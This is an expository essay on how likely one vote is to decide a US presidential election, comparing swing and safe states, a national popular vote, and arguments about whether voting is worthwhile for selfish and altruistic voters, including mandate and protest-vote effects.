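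The chance that a vote in a safe state is decisive also depends on what causes the extreme outcomes in a forecast. If a national swing produces a tie in California, the winner doesn't need its electors. A vote there can decide the presidency only if something moves California by 20 points and leaves the rest of the country close. A forecast that gives each state large, independent swings makes this combination too likely.

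FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecast seems to have had this fault. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) analyses its 40,000 simulations. If Trump won New Jersey, which happened in about 1 percent of them, his chance of winning Pennsylvania rose only from 13 to 39 percent, and his chance in Alaska fell from 80 to 58 percent. It is hard to see why a Republican win in New Jersey would make one in Alaska less likely. Trump also tended to do worse in Mississippi when he did better in Washington. Silver replied that the correlations came from detailed data and that the criticisms were more debatable than wrong.

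Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman recommend that forecasters who want wider tails add them to the national swing rather than to each state separately. A tie in California would then be more likely, but it would hardly ever decide the election. The 2008 study instead applied its wider tails to each state's result in the simulations where that state was necessary, which allows for a huge local surprise in a close national election. Its figures of about 1 in a billion may therefore be much too high.

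But local surprises do happen. A reader of the 2020 post suggested that one state might disqualify many postal ballots while its neighbours did not. A court could also remove a candidate from the ballot in one state. Such events are rare, but so are the other events that could make a Californian's vote decisive. We can say with confidence only that p is hundreds of times smaller in the safest states than in the swing states, and possibly millions.

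### Large states and Banzhaf's index

Voting power can also be measured without forecasting the election. In the 1960s the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed an index that gives the chance that one vote is decisive if everyone votes by tossing a fair coin. By this index, voters in large states have the most power in the Electoral College, and Banzhaf (1968) accused the system of discriminating against everyone else.

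Gelman and Katz explain how the index produces this result in *How much does a vote count?* (2001). If each voter chooses by coin toss, the chance of a tie in a state with m voters is proportional to 1/√m. The chance that the state is necessary is roughly proportional to its number of electors, and so to m. The product of the two chances is proportional to √m, so each voter in a state with four times as many voters has twice as much power.

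On this measure, a Californian voter has nearly twice the power of a Pennsylvanian. California has 54 electors and about 16 million voters, and Pennsylvania has 19 electors and about 7 million. The index doesn't account for how heavily Californians vote for Democrats, so it ranks the two in the wrong order and is off by an enormous factor.

Large states do not have much closer elections than small ones, so in practice the chance of a tie in a state is roughly inversely proportional to its number of voters. The number of electors rises roughly in proportion to the number of voters. These two effects cancel, so a state's size makes little difference to how much one vote counts. The smallest states have a slight advantage because every state gets at least three electors.

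The index is useful for comparing voting rules. People who design a constitution may not want its fairness to depend on which party is popular in which state this decade, and Gelman and Katz accept coin-toss voting as a benchmark for such comparisons. But the index isn't useful to a voter who already knows how her state usually votes.

### One national electorate

Jon Murphy thinks a national popular vote would make each ballot matter less. In the comments on Econlib in November 2020, he compared voting to picking the only brown M&M from a bowl. Pennsylvania's bowl has 9 million, roughly the state's number of registered voters, and the national bowl has 150 million. He argued that moving to a national vote "dilutes the votes of people" because the chance of picking the brown one falls. David Henderson agreed that a vote would count even less than it does now.

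To test this, suppose 155 million people vote, the candidate with more votes wins, and the forecast for the national vote share is normally distributed. The density formula for a single electorate then gives these values of p.

| Forecast for the favourite's share | Standard deviation | p for every voter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 points | 1 in 12 million |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 1 in 19 million |
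| 51.5% | 2.5 points | 1 in 23 million |
| 54% | 2.5 points | 1 in 70 million |

The second row best matches Silver's forecast in the summer of 2024, when a typical error was about 5 points in the margin, or 2.5 points in a candidate's share. A national vote would have lowered p for a Pennsylvanian from 1 in 3.4 million to about 1 in 19 million. Murphy is therefore right about Pennsylvania, but p falls by a factor of about 6, not the factor of 17 between his two bowls. He left out the Electoral College, under which a tie in Pennsylvania would have decided the presidency at most about a third of the time, whereas a national tie would always decide it.

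He is wrong about most of the country. If a California voter has a 1 in a billion chance of deciding the election, a national popular vote would multiply that chance by about 50. In the District of Columbia, based on the 2008 estimate, it would multiply the chance by about 26,000. The average voter's chance would also have risen slightly in 2024, from 1 in 28 million to 1 in 19 million, but the assumptions are too rough to rely on a difference that small.

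Murphy's claim would have been closer to the truth in 1992. The 1998 paper by Gelman and colleagues forecast a national Democratic share of 51.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. With 92 million voters, the chance of a national tie was 1 in 13.3 million. The chance of a decisive tie was slightly higher in all but eight states. Far fewer states were safe for either party then, and as more became safe, the chance of a decisive vote under the Electoral College became concentrated in fewer places.

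Theory gives some reason to expect that a popular vote would give the average voter a better chance of being decisive. Gelman and Katz prove that no other system gives a higher average chance if everyone votes by tossing a coin. With nine voters and a simple majority, a voter is decisive if the other eight split 4–4, which happens 27 percent of the time. If the nine are instead divided into three groups of three, each casting a single block vote, a voter is decisive only if the other two members of her group disagree and the other two groups also disagree. That happens 25 percent of the time.

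Gelman and Katz took the actual results of each presidential election from 1960 to 2000, added random errors, and calculated the average chance of a decisive vote under a popular vote, the present system and a system with one elector for each congressional district. The averages varied greatly from year to year, but hardly at all between systems. A national vote would therefore mostly redistribute influence among voters, with little change in the total. The comparison assumes that people would vote the same way under different rules, which is doubtful, since campaigns would have a reason to seek votes in California and Texas.

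The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact would achieve this redistribution without a constitutional amendment. In late 2026 it was 48 electoral votes short. Its promoter, National Popular Vote (2026), believes it could gain them because the November midterms gave Democrats the governorship and both legislative chambers in Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin, Nevada and Arizona. If no state outside these five joins, the compact needs Pennsylvania, Michigan and any two of the other three.

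The compact's legal position is unsettled. Wegman (2026), in *The Supreme Court Tees Up Electoral College Reform*, argues that more than a century of nearly unanimous Supreme Court decisions has prepared the way for it. Opponents say it requires Congress's consent. Lopez (2026), in *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach*, reports that the compact could reach a critical milestone soon but still faces hurdles.

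## Whether a small chance is worth acting on

A Pennsylvanian had about a 1 in 3.4 million chance of deciding the 2024 presidential election, based on Nate Silver's summer forecast. In the safest states the chance was at least hundreds of times smaller. Some economists treat all these chances as zero for practical purposes. David Henderson, for example, wrote that a vote makes no difference on the margin. Pierre Lemieux wrote on Econlib in 2022 that anyone who votes to influence the result in anything larger than a small committee "must suffer from cognitive limitation or love gambling".

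Lemieux cited one of the better estimates, the 2008 average of 1 in 60 million, and remarked that it is about five times the chance of winning the Powerball jackpot, which is 1 in 292 million. But whether a lottery ticket is a good buy depends on the prize as well as the odds. At Powerball's odds, a $2 ticket is worth its price on average only if the jackpot is above $584 million. Gelman, Silver and Edlin also compare a vote to a lottery ticket, one whose prize is a change in national policy that could improve hundreds of millions of lives. The careers charity 80,000 Hours quotes their comparison in *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?*

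When a reader asked about expected value, Lemieux granted that the objection could be valid in certain cases, such as when the benefit is infinite. But a large enough finite benefit also works. Voting is worthwhile if the benefit of changing the outcome (B) is greater than the cost of voting divided by the chance of deciding the election (c/p). If casting a ballot costs $30 in time and trouble, voting is worthwhile for a Pennsylvanian only if B is more than $102 million. That would be an absurdly large benefit for one person, but it is small for a whole country.

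### Counting benefits to other people

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) built their defence of voting on this difference. In *Voting as a Rational Choice*, they divide the stakes into what the voter gains and what everyone else gains. Voting is then worthwhile if

p(B<sub>self</sub> + αNb) > c

B<sub>self</sub> is the voter's own gain if the better candidate wins, N is the number of other people affected, and b is their average gain. The weight α is how much the voter cares about a dollar for a stranger compared with a dollar for herself. It is 0 for a selfish voter and 1 for someone who counts everybody equally.

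In a competitive race, p is roughly K/n, where n is the number of voters and K depends on how close and how uncertain the race is. Substituting this into the formula gives two terms:

K × B<sub>self</sub>/n + K × α × b × (N/n)

The first term shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, but the second doesn't, because N/n, the ratio of people to voters, stays about the same. In the United States that ratio is a little over 2.

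If two elections are equally competitive and have the same average benefit per person, one vote is 10,000 times less likely to decide the result in a country of 100 million voters than in a town of 10,000, but 10,000 times as many people gain if it does. A selfish voter's reason to vote is therefore 10,000 times weaker in the country, while a public-spirited voter's is just as strong. As Science News' *Counting how votes count* explains, the argument works if the total benefit grows at least as fast as the chance of deciding the election shrinks.

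The model is about what can justify voting. In the comments on *A new argument for estimating the probability*, Gelman said that he doesn't think people vote out of economic rationality, and that voting isn't rational for everyone. He thinks it can be rational for people who care about others when the stakes are high and the race looks close. He seems to act on this view. Brian (2008) wrote in *Go Vote!*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, that Gelman had skipped the previous year's local elections because the races weren't close.

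In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Barnett turns the same idea into a simple test. He writes the total stakes as bN, where N is now the number of citizens, and assumes that the chance of a tie, t, is at least 1/N. Since p is half of t, the value of one added vote is

½ × t × bN ≥ ½ × (1/N) × bN = b/2

Voting is therefore worthwhile if b is more than 2c, that is, if the better candidate's victory benefits the average citizen by more than twice the cost of voting. If voting costs $30, the victory must be worth more than $60 per citizen. Toby Ord reaches nearly the same rule in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, where voting is worthwhile roughly when the benefit to the average citizen exceeds the cost.

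Both rules are for a single electorate, as Ord cautions. For a presidential voter, the test has to use the chance in her own state:

b > c/(pN)

### A selfish voter and a public-spirited one

Suppose the better candidate's victory is worth $500 to each of 330 million people, so B is $165 billion for the country. One voter counts only his own $500, and another counts everybody's gains equally. The last column of the table shows how much the victory would have to be worth per person for the second voter to recover a $30 cost.

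| Chance of deciding the election, p | Value to the selfish voter | Value to the public | Break-even benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3.4 million (Pennsylvania, 2024) | 0.015 cents | $48,500 | $0.31 |
| 1 in 28 million (average voter, 2024) | 0.002 cents | $5,900 | $2.55 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00005 cents | $165 | $91 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.0000005 cents | $1.65 | $9,091 |

The selfish voter should stay at home in every row of the table, and having more money at stake hardly changes this. *Voting Self-interestedly is Immoral and Irrational* gives the example of someone who would gain $100,000 if a candidate won and has a 1 in a million chance of deciding the election. His vote is worth 10 cents to him, or $10 if he is rich enough to expect a $10 million tax cut. People who vote because of the benefit to the public therefore have no reason to choose the candidate who is better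 for them financially, since their personal gain would never have been enough to make them vote.

In Pennsylvania, the argument requires only slight concern for others. Voting costs $30 and has an expected benefit to others of $48,500, so it is enough for a voter to value a stranger's dollar 1/1,600 as much as her own. If the chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in a billion, she must value it 18 percent as much, which is a lot to ask on behalf of 330 million strangers. At 1 in 100 billion, she would have to care about strangers 18 times as much as about herself.

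Brian's complaint that the model makes "fairly heroic assumptions" is therefore less serious than his complaint that it gives most Americans no reason to vote.

### Where the $500 comes from

The $500 is an assumption. Barnett takes federal tax revenue of more than $3 trillion a year, about $10,000 per citizen, and supposes that one candidate would spend it 5 percent more efficiently. He offers no evidence that any two candidates have differed by that amount. He notes that American military operations in Iraq and Afghanistan cost between $1.4 trillion and $3.5 trillion, more than $4,000 per citizen, so a single decision can be worth far more than $500. He also admits that the stakes can be close to zero, for example if one candidate would help rural voters about as much as the other would help urban ones.

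| Benefit per person | Value at 1 in 3.4 million | Value at 1 in 1 billion | Value at 1 in 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $970 | $3.30 | $0.03 |
| $100 | $9,700 | $33 | $0.33 |
| $500 | $48,500 | $165 | $1.65 |
| $2,000 | $194,000 | $660 | $6.60 |

If voting costs $30, the guess about stakes changes the answer only in the middle column, where voting is worth the time at $500 per person but not at $10.

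*Vote for Charity's Sake* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2008) estimated that voting in a battleground state such as Colorado or New Mexico may be equivalent to giving other people $30,000 to $50,000. If one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, this implies that the outcome is worth roughly $1,000 to $1,600 per American.

80,000 Hours also uses a chance of 1 in 10 million. If one party would spend 0.5 percent of national income on foreign aid and the other 0.3 percent, a vote for the first party adds an expected $17,800 to aid. If the risk of nuclear war over four years is 1 in 1,000 under one candidate and 1 in 500 under the other, a vote for the safer candidate is worth about $25,000 to Americans, assuming each would pay $1 million to avoid dying in such a war.

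80,000 Hours' best-known figure is that a voter with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election has expected influence over $1.75 million, since the federal government spends about $17.5 trillion in four years. The expected benefit is smaller, because much of the budget would be the same under either candidate, and moving a dollar from a decent use to a better one gains only the difference between them. Barnett's $500 is about 1 percent of the $53,000 that the government spends per American in a term, which doesn't seem too high.

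Jason Brennan objects to the whole procedure in *It’s EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn’t EA* (2020). "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donated time and money. Its members normally want careful measurements before they recommend a charity, but Brennan complains that they "often just assign subjective values" to the difference between two candidates. He adds that a lot of research finds parties and candidates have little or no effect on policy.

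He is right that nobody has measured these stakes as researchers measure the effect of a malaria net, but that doesn't mean they are small. 80,000 Hours' example of George W. Bush suggests that they can be huge and still very hard to add up. Bush chose to invade Iraq, which led to the deaths of hundreds of thousands of civilians and cost trillions of dollars. He also greatly increased spending on HIV drugs in Africa, which likely prevented several million deaths and probably would not have happened without him. A voter in November 2000 could hardly have foreseen either decision, so the greater difficulty is knowing which candidate is better.

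### The chance of backing the wrong candidate

Let q be the probability that the voter has picked the better candidate. If she is right, her vote has an expected benefit of pB. If she is wrong, it does an expected pB of harm. Before she knows which, the value of her vote is

q × pB − (1 − q) × pB = (2q − 1)pB

A vote has half its full expected value if the voter has a 75 percent chance of picking the better candidate, as 80,000 Hours also notes, and none if the voter does no better than chance.

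| Chance of being right, q | 2q − 1 | Value at 1 in 3.4 million | Value at 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $48,500 | $165 |
| 75% | 0.5 | $24,300 | $83 |
| 60% | 0.2 | $9,700 | $33 |
| 51% | 0.02 | $970 | $3.30 |
| 50% | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 40% | −0.2 | −$9,700 | −$33 |

In Pennsylvania, a voter who is only slightly more likely than chance to pick the better candidate still does more expected good than the $30 her trip costs. But a voter who is slightly less likely than chance to do so causes as much expected harm, and voters may not be able to tell from how they feel on election day which kind they are.

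Brennan and the philosopher Christopher Freiman make this point against Barnett and others in *Why Swing-State Voting Is Not Effective Altruism*. As Liron and Enoch summarise it, the less certain voters are that their choice is the better one, the less confident they should be that voting is worth the effort, because its expected value may be negative. Liron and Enoch set this problem aside and accept that many elections meet Barnett's condition on the stakes.

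Brennan also asks whether, if voting for a Democrat is like donating $5,000 to charity, voting for a Republican is like stealing $5,000. The arithmetic above implies that it is, if the Democrat really is better. That implication is uncomfortable, but it doesn't refute the arithmetic. Brennan had already written on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians in 2012 that a larger effect for each vote would make it harder for him to deny a duty to vote and easier to argue that people who vote must do it well.

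The formula can mislead because it assumes that the stakes are the same size whichever candidate is better. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Adams is better by $1,000 per person and a 40 percent chance that Baker is better by $200. Her expected gain from an Adams victory is $600 minus $80, or $520 per person. That figure already includes the chance that she is wrong, so multiplying it by 2q − 1, which is 0.2 here, would count the same doubt twice. The factor applies only to an estimate of how much better the better candidate is, whichever one that is.

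80,000 Hours sets out a sceptical argument, based on epistemic modesty, about how reliable a voter can expect her judgement to be. Her vote can decide an election only if about half the voters disagree with her. If they are as well informed and thoughtful as she is, half of the people like her are wrong, and she has no principled reason to think she is in the half that is right.

80,000 Hours replies that many voters know very little and aren't asking which candidate would be better for everyone. In a survey before the 2014 election, only 38 percent of Americans knew that Republicans controlled the House of Representatives. In another that year, only 20 percent knew that the federal government spends more on Social Security than on foreign aid, transportation and interest on the government debt, and 33 percent thought that foreign aid, the smallest of these items, was the largest. Some people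 vote from habit, loyalty or self-interest. Someone who looks up the basic facts and considers everyone's interests should choose better than these voters do.

This reply justifies a q above 50 percent for such a voter, but it doesn't help much in estimating how far above. A voter can know who controls the House without knowing which president will start a war. Brennan thinks most people's attachment to a party has arbitrary historical causes unrelated to anyone's interests, and that they should regard themselves as about as likely to do harm as good. A partisan who has read a great deal may only have found better arguments for a choice she made when she was young.

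Barnett answers the argument from ignorance by distinguishing whether voting is rational given the beliefs voters actually have from whether it is rational given the beliefs they ought to have on the evidence. He imagines Charlie, who foolishly believes that a candidate is the messiah and that he has a 50 percent chance of tipping the election for her by himself. Given those beliefs, Charlie should vote, but that conclusion is uninteresting. Barnett asks the second question and assumes a well-informed citizen. He suggests that his conclusion may be compatible with those of Brennan, Freiman and other critics who stress voters' ignorance.

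The distinction protects Barnett's argument but narrows it. He defends voting by people who have assessed the candidates realistically, and a reader still has to decide whether she is one of them. The distinction also clarifies that q is how often judgments formed the way hers was, on similar evidence, turn out to be right. Charlie's q could therefore be anything, even though he is 100 percent confident.

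### Better uses of the time

So far the cost of voting, c, has been $30, but c also includes the value of whatever else the voter could have done. Freiman's *A Quick Argument Against Voting* describes a driver on her way to the polls who sees a baseball hit a child in the eye. She should obviously take the child to hospital, even if that means missing the vote. Freiman argues that everyone faces the same choice at every election. In the few hours it takes to study the candidates and vote, a person could earn $50 for the Seva Foundation, enough, he says, to prevent one person from going blind.

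Freiman calls the vote "inconsequential", but how much a vote matters differs between states. Comparing it with the $50 donation requires an estimate of how much good the donation does. 80,000 Hours supposes, for illustration, that $1 given to the very best charity can do as much good as giving $100 to people in one's own country, which would make the donation worth $5,000. With stakes of $500 per person, a Pennsylvanian's vote is worth almost ten times as much as the donation if she is certain to be right, and slightly less than the donation if she is 55 percent reliable. Where the chance of deciding the election is 1 in a billion, the donation is worth 30 times as much as the vote even if she is certain to be right. For an infallible voter, the two are equal when the chance is 1 in 33 million. Freiman's advice is therefore sound for most of the country, but in a swing state it depends on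 how good the voter's judgment is.

Brennan and Freiman (2025), in *There Is No Institutional Duty to Vote*, concede that the opportunity cost of voting isn't always high, but they give the example of a well-paid worker in Washington, DC, who could spend an hour earning $100 for an effective charity instead of registering and voting. They put the chance of that worker's vote deciding the 2020 election at 1 in 240 trillion. With stakes of $165 billion, the vote's expected value is less than a tenth of a cent.

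They then extend the conclusion to voters outside swing states. In a state where the chance is 1 in a billion, it holds only if the charity is unusually good. A vote there is worth $165 to the public, which is more than $100 in cash but much less than the $10,000 of good that a $100 donation would do at 80,000 Hours' exchange rate.

A reader of Freiman's post had a different objection. There is almost always something better to do than any given good deed, he wrote, but "ARE you going to do that ideal thing?" He asked whether Freiman had worked overtime for the Seva Foundation on the last election day or had just not voted. This is a fair use of marginal reasoning, because what a voter gives up is whatever they would actually have done with the hour, which might be watching television.

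Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, claims that the time people give to others should go where it does the most good, but he takes no stand on how much time they owe. He gives the example of Harriet, a heart surgeon who operates for free and who should not study candidates and vote if a patient would die in the meantime. He also compares political action to joining a crew building a fence around a lake where children are drowning. If the crew already has too many volunteers, or will have too few even if a newcomer joins, the newcomer should be a lifeguard instead.

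The lake example leaves out the case that matters to a swing-state voter, in which nobody knows whether the crew is one person short. If an extra builder had a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a fence that would save 10,000 children, joining the crew would save ten children on average, more than the "several" Freiman's lifeguard rescues. Freiman accepts that effective altruists should work for political change where it does the most good, so his disagreement with Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan is mostly about the numbers.

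One of those numbers is the time it takes to vote well. In a passage on Econlib, Freiman grants that casting a ballot takes about an hour, but he compares voting to the SAT, a college admissions test that lasts a few hours and takes far longer to prepare for. 80,000 Hours estimates that voting takes 10 to 100 times as long for someone who ignores politics between elections and needs the equivalent of a week's work to choose a candidate. For someone who follows politics anyway, preparing takes almost no extra time.

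Whether a week of study is worthwhile also depends on the state. Raising q by some amount raises the value of a vote by twice that amount times pB. If 40 hours of study, worth $1,200 at $30 an hour, raised a voter's reliability from 55 to 65 percent, the gain would be $9,700 in Pennsylvania and $33 in a state where the chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in a billion. 80,000 Hours suggests that people without a week to spare ask a bright friend who shares their values and follows politics more closely, or look up which candidate the rest of the world prefers.

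### Chances too small to count

Some people accept the arithmetic but still can't believe that a sensible person would act on a chance of one in several million. Barnett admits that he feels this too, and imagines thinking of a 1 in 100 million chance, "That is just not going to happen, period." He replies first that voting to change the outcome often has a positive expected value, even if people may ignore such small chances. Most philosophers who write about voting have denied that it does.

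His other reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose nuclear engineers ignored every risk of one in a million or less. Each of a reactor's many components might have a one in a million chance, on any day, of failing and causing a catastrophe. With many reactors, the engineers would soon have run that risk a million times. Parfit concluded that, when the stakes are very high, "no chance, however small, should be ignored".

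The reactor case differs somewhat from voting because the engineer is responsible for all the components, and together their risks are large. A Pennsylvanian who votes in 15 presidential elections, each with a 1 in 3.4 million chance, has about a 1 in 227,000 chance of ever deciding one. She can be practically certain that she never will. But her vote is one of many that a campaign might gain. In Silver's simulations, about 68,000 extra votes in Pennsylvania raised Harris's chance of winning by roughly two percentage points, which could not have happened if each of those votes had added nothing.

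Ignoring small chances also requires choosing a cutoff. In the 2024 comments, Gelman discussed an article by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who held that the chance of a decisive vote is below 1 in 10,000 and that its exact value therefore doesn't matter. Gelman replied that the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion matters a lot for a decision. With stakes of $165 billion, a vote's expected value is $165,000 at the first chance and $165 at the second. A rule that treats both chances as zero ignores the main reason for voters in different states to act differently.

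There are still good reasons to be wary of acting on tiny probabilities. Barnett cites Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger promises a fantastic reward tomorrow in return for a wallet today. However much the victim doubts the promise, the mugger can raise the reward until handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. Something is wrong with that reasoning, and one possible remedy is to ignore chances below some threshold.

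A swing-state voter can estimate her chance of deciding the election from polls, past forecasting errors and the record of close elections, whereas the victim has only the mugger's word. Her stakes are limited to what a president can do, while the mugger can promise more whenever the victim doubts him. A threshold for ignoring small chances could rule out the mugger's offer and still be well below 1 in 3.4 million.

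The worry is stronger in the safest states. Suppose a forecast gives a voter a 1 in 100 billion chance of deciding the election, but she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100 million. Her average chance is then about 1 in 9 billion, and her vote is worth about $18 to the public instead of $1.65. More than nine tenths of that value comes from her guess about how the forecast might fail, and she could reasonably refuse to act on such a guess. Even if she trusted it, she wouldn't vote for the sake of the outcome if voting cost her $30.

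## What a vote does when it does not change the winner

In the safest states, a vote's chance of deciding the presidency is too small to justify even an hour of the voter's time. People there still hear that their ballots add to a mandate, send the parties a message or keep a small party alive. These benefits belong to s, the value of a vote apart from its chance of changing the winner. Most of them come from thousands or millions of votes together, so the test for a single vote is the same as in choosing a winner, namely how much would change if that ballot were missing.

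### Margins and mandates

A president who wins by ten points may claim a mandate, meaning public approval for an ambitious programme, while one who barely wins may have to bargain. If policy depends on the margin as well as the winner, every vote shifts policy slightly, including votes in safe states.

Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray (2014), in *The Marginal Voter's Curse*, model this with two parties that want policies at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 1. In simplified notation, the resulting policy is

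x = wv + (1 − w)W

Here v is the vote share of the party that wants policy 1, and W is 1 if that party wins and 0 if it loses. The weight w measures how closely policy follows the vote share. If w is 0, policy depends only on who wins. If w is 1, crossing 50 percent has no special effect, and each vote moves policy slightly.

A vote for the trailing party changes the vote share more than a vote for the leading party. If a party has three votes out of five, one more raises its share from 60 to 67 percent, but one more for its opponent lowers it to 50. With n voters, an extra vote for a party raises its share by about (1 − v)/n, where v is the party's current share, so a Republican vote in California moves the state's vote share slightly more than a Democratic vote does.

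Herrera and colleagues conclude that in large elections, the small effect a vote has without changing the winner matters far more than its chance of deciding the winner. That effect shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of voters, n, while the chance of a tie shrinks exponentially. But the exponential decline comes from the coin-toss model's assumptions. With an uncertain forecast, the chance of a tie is about f(1/2)/n, where f is the probability density of a candidate's forecast vote share, so it shrinks no faster than the vote's other effect.

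Which effect is larger depends on the race. With the even forecast used earlier, where f(1/2) is about 8, one vote raises a candidate's chance of winning by 4/n and her vote share by 0.5/n. The effect on who wins is larger unless w is above 8/9. If the favourite expects 65 percent, f(1/2) falls to 0.089, and a vote for her has a larger effect through her vote share once w is above about 11 percent.

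A president's mandate presumably depends on the national margin, to which voters in every state contribute equally. Suppose each extra point of that margin moved policy by 1 percent of the difference between the two possible presidencies. A point was about 1.55 million votes in 2024, so one vote would have had the same average effect on policy as a 1 in 155 million chance of choosing the president. That is 1/46 of a Pennsylvanian's chance of deciding the election, but about six times a voter's chance in a safe state where it is 1 in a billion. If a point moved policy by only a tenth as much, one vote would be equivalent to a 1 in 1.55 billion chance.

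The case for voting to build a mandate depends on how strongly politicians respond to margins, and the evidence is mixed. Herrera and colleagues cite research finding that presidents who win by larger margins pursue more major policy changes, that senators with larger margins moderate their positions less before their next election, and that bond investors expect bigger policy changes after landslides. *Mandate and paternalism* (Faravelli, Man and Walsh, 2015) starts from the finding that House members with larger margins vote in a more partisan way on average.

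All of this could be true even if politicians in Washington ignored margins. A member who wins by 40 points usually represents a very partisan district, whose voters want a partisan record. A presidential landslide tends to bring extra seats in Congress, which make large changes easier to pass. To separate cause from correlation, economists have studied House races that one party barely won, because luck partly determines which party is stronger at the next election. They found that electoral strength had no effect on how members voted in the House. There have been too few presidential elections to run a similar test on presidents. A mandate effect of 1 percent per point is possible, but nobody has shown that it exists.

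### Henderson's doubt about one vote

David Henderson raised a more basic objection on Econlib in 2016. He doubted that one vote in the margin could affect anything if nobody notices it. He was answering Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Harper, who had worked in Congress, said that members judge one another's strength by their margins, and that a new member who wins re-election easily gains influence at once. "OK, but let's not lose our numeracy", Henderson replied. He asked readers to recall how many votes a candidate they had supported won by, and bet that most could guess only to the nearest thousand.

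A reader asked whether littering was rational too, since one more piece of litter hardly matters. The economist Don Boudreaux replied that a piece of litter makes the world slightly dirtier, but a vote that doesn't affect who wins changes nothing of substance. He granted that the comparison would work if the size of the majority mattered. Henderson rejected the comparison even in that case, because people notice litter but "virtually no one can distinguish 10,000 votes from 10,001 votes".

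A single vote can affect how large a margin seems, even though nobody can notice a one-vote difference. If everyone in Congress rounds margins to the nearest thousand, one extra vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising the rounded margin by a thousand votes. On average, it raises the perceived margin by one vote, just as it would if everyone knew the exact count. The same reasoning applies to recounts.

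Henderson's appeal to numeracy is a better guide to the size of the effect. One more vote for Trump in 2024 would have raised his national share by about 0.0000003 percentage points. That increase might still be worth something when multiplied by the stakes of a presidency, but it is too small for a voter to see in the result.

### Messages to the parties

A large margin may strengthen a winner, which her own supporters sometimes don't want. If they want her to win but also to drop an unpopular policy, some may consider voting for a minor candidate, spoiling their ballots or even backing her opponent. *A Theory of Protest Voting* (Myatt 2012) analyses this choice using two thresholds for her vote. She loses if her vote is below the lower threshold, and wins so easily that she ignores the protest if it is above the higher one. These supporters most want a result between the two.

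A ballot can therefore be pivotal in two ways. At the lower threshold (L), a loyal vote saves the candidate from defeat. At the higher one (H), a protest vote prevents a landslide. A supporter should protest if

Pr(pivotal at H) × value of a successful protest > Pr(pivotal at L) × value of her winning

Myatt shows that in a large electorate, the probability that one vote decides whether a candidate reaches a given threshold is about the density of the forecast at that threshold, divided by the number of voters. The same formula gives the chance of a tie when the threshold is 50 percent.

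Suppose the candidate needs 50 percent to win and will reconsider her policy if she gets less than 58 percent. The forecast has a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Forecast for the candidate | Density at 50% | Density at 58% | A supporter should protest if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 10.6 | 1.8 | the protest matters at least 6 times as much as her winning |
| 60% | 0.05 | 10.6 | the protest matters at least 1/200 as much as her winning |

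In the safe race, one vote is far more likely to make a protest succeed than to cost the candidate the election. With a million voters, the chance that it makes the protest succeed is still only about 1 in 94,000. That chance is spread over many possible results because the level of support at which the candidate would change her mind is uncertain. If no result would change her mind, a protest vote achieves nothing.

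In Myatt's model, each supporter has less reason to protest when other supporters are likely to, because their protests put the candidate in more danger. Myatt therefore calls protest votes strategic substitutes. When the candidate becomes more popular, her supporters feel safer and protest more, which offsets some or all of her gain in votes. If she also knows that many protesters like her, she takes a large protest less seriously, so persuading her requires an even larger one. Her extra popularity can then lower her vote. *Protest voting in the laboratory* (2020) reports an experiment in which the offsetting effect appeared but was weaker than the theory predicts.

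Votes can also inform people other than the winner. According to Myatt's summary, Thomas Piketty (2000) distinguished three purposes of voting as communication: persuading mainstream parties to change their policies, learning which candidates could attract enough support in later elections, and influencing other citizens' opinions and future votes. Piketty concentrated on the last. Meirowitz and Shotts point out in *Pivots Versus Signals in Elections* (2007) that in his model a single ballot still sends a message only in the improbable event that it tips what other people conclude from the result.

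In Meirowitz and Shotts's model, every vote instead has a small effect. Voters take part in two elections. The candidates in the first have fixed positions, but those in the second study the first result and move to where they think the median voter is. Each vote for the right-wing candidate in the first election therefore moves both later candidates slightly to the right.

Meirowitz and Shotts calculate how voters balance the two motives in an electorate of three. Voters' ideal policies lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the candidates in the first election stand at 0.5 and 1. A voter who cared only about who won that election would vote for the right-wing candidate if her ideal policy was above 0.75. If she cared only about sending a message, her cutoff would be 0.5. When both matter, the cutoff is about 0.65, so a voter at 0.7 supports the right-wing candidate even though the other one is closer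 to her. As the electorate grows, sending a message becomes the dominant motive, and the cutoff approaches what it would be if the first election were only an opinion poll.

Like the result about margins, this one depends on voters' preferences being independent draws from a known distribution. Myatt points out that the model therefore leaves out uncertainty about the electorate as a whole. With such uncertainty, the chance of a tie and the effect of one vote on politicians' beliefs are both roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, and neither necessarily outweighs the other. In a safe state, the effect on beliefs may well be larger, but only because the chance of deciding the winner is so small.

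The model also makes the message of a vote unusually clear because it has two candidates and one left–right scale. Real ballots are harder to interpret. In Cato Unbound's *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Enemy's Enemy*, Nicholas Sarwark, then chair of the Libertarian Party, compares a vote to a price signal, since producers learn very little from a single purchase but a lot from many. He warns libertarians that if they vote for a Democrat to rebuke Trump, politicians will interpret their votes as support for the whole Democratic programme. He thinks this happened to libertarians who voted for Obama in 2008 to punish the Republicans.

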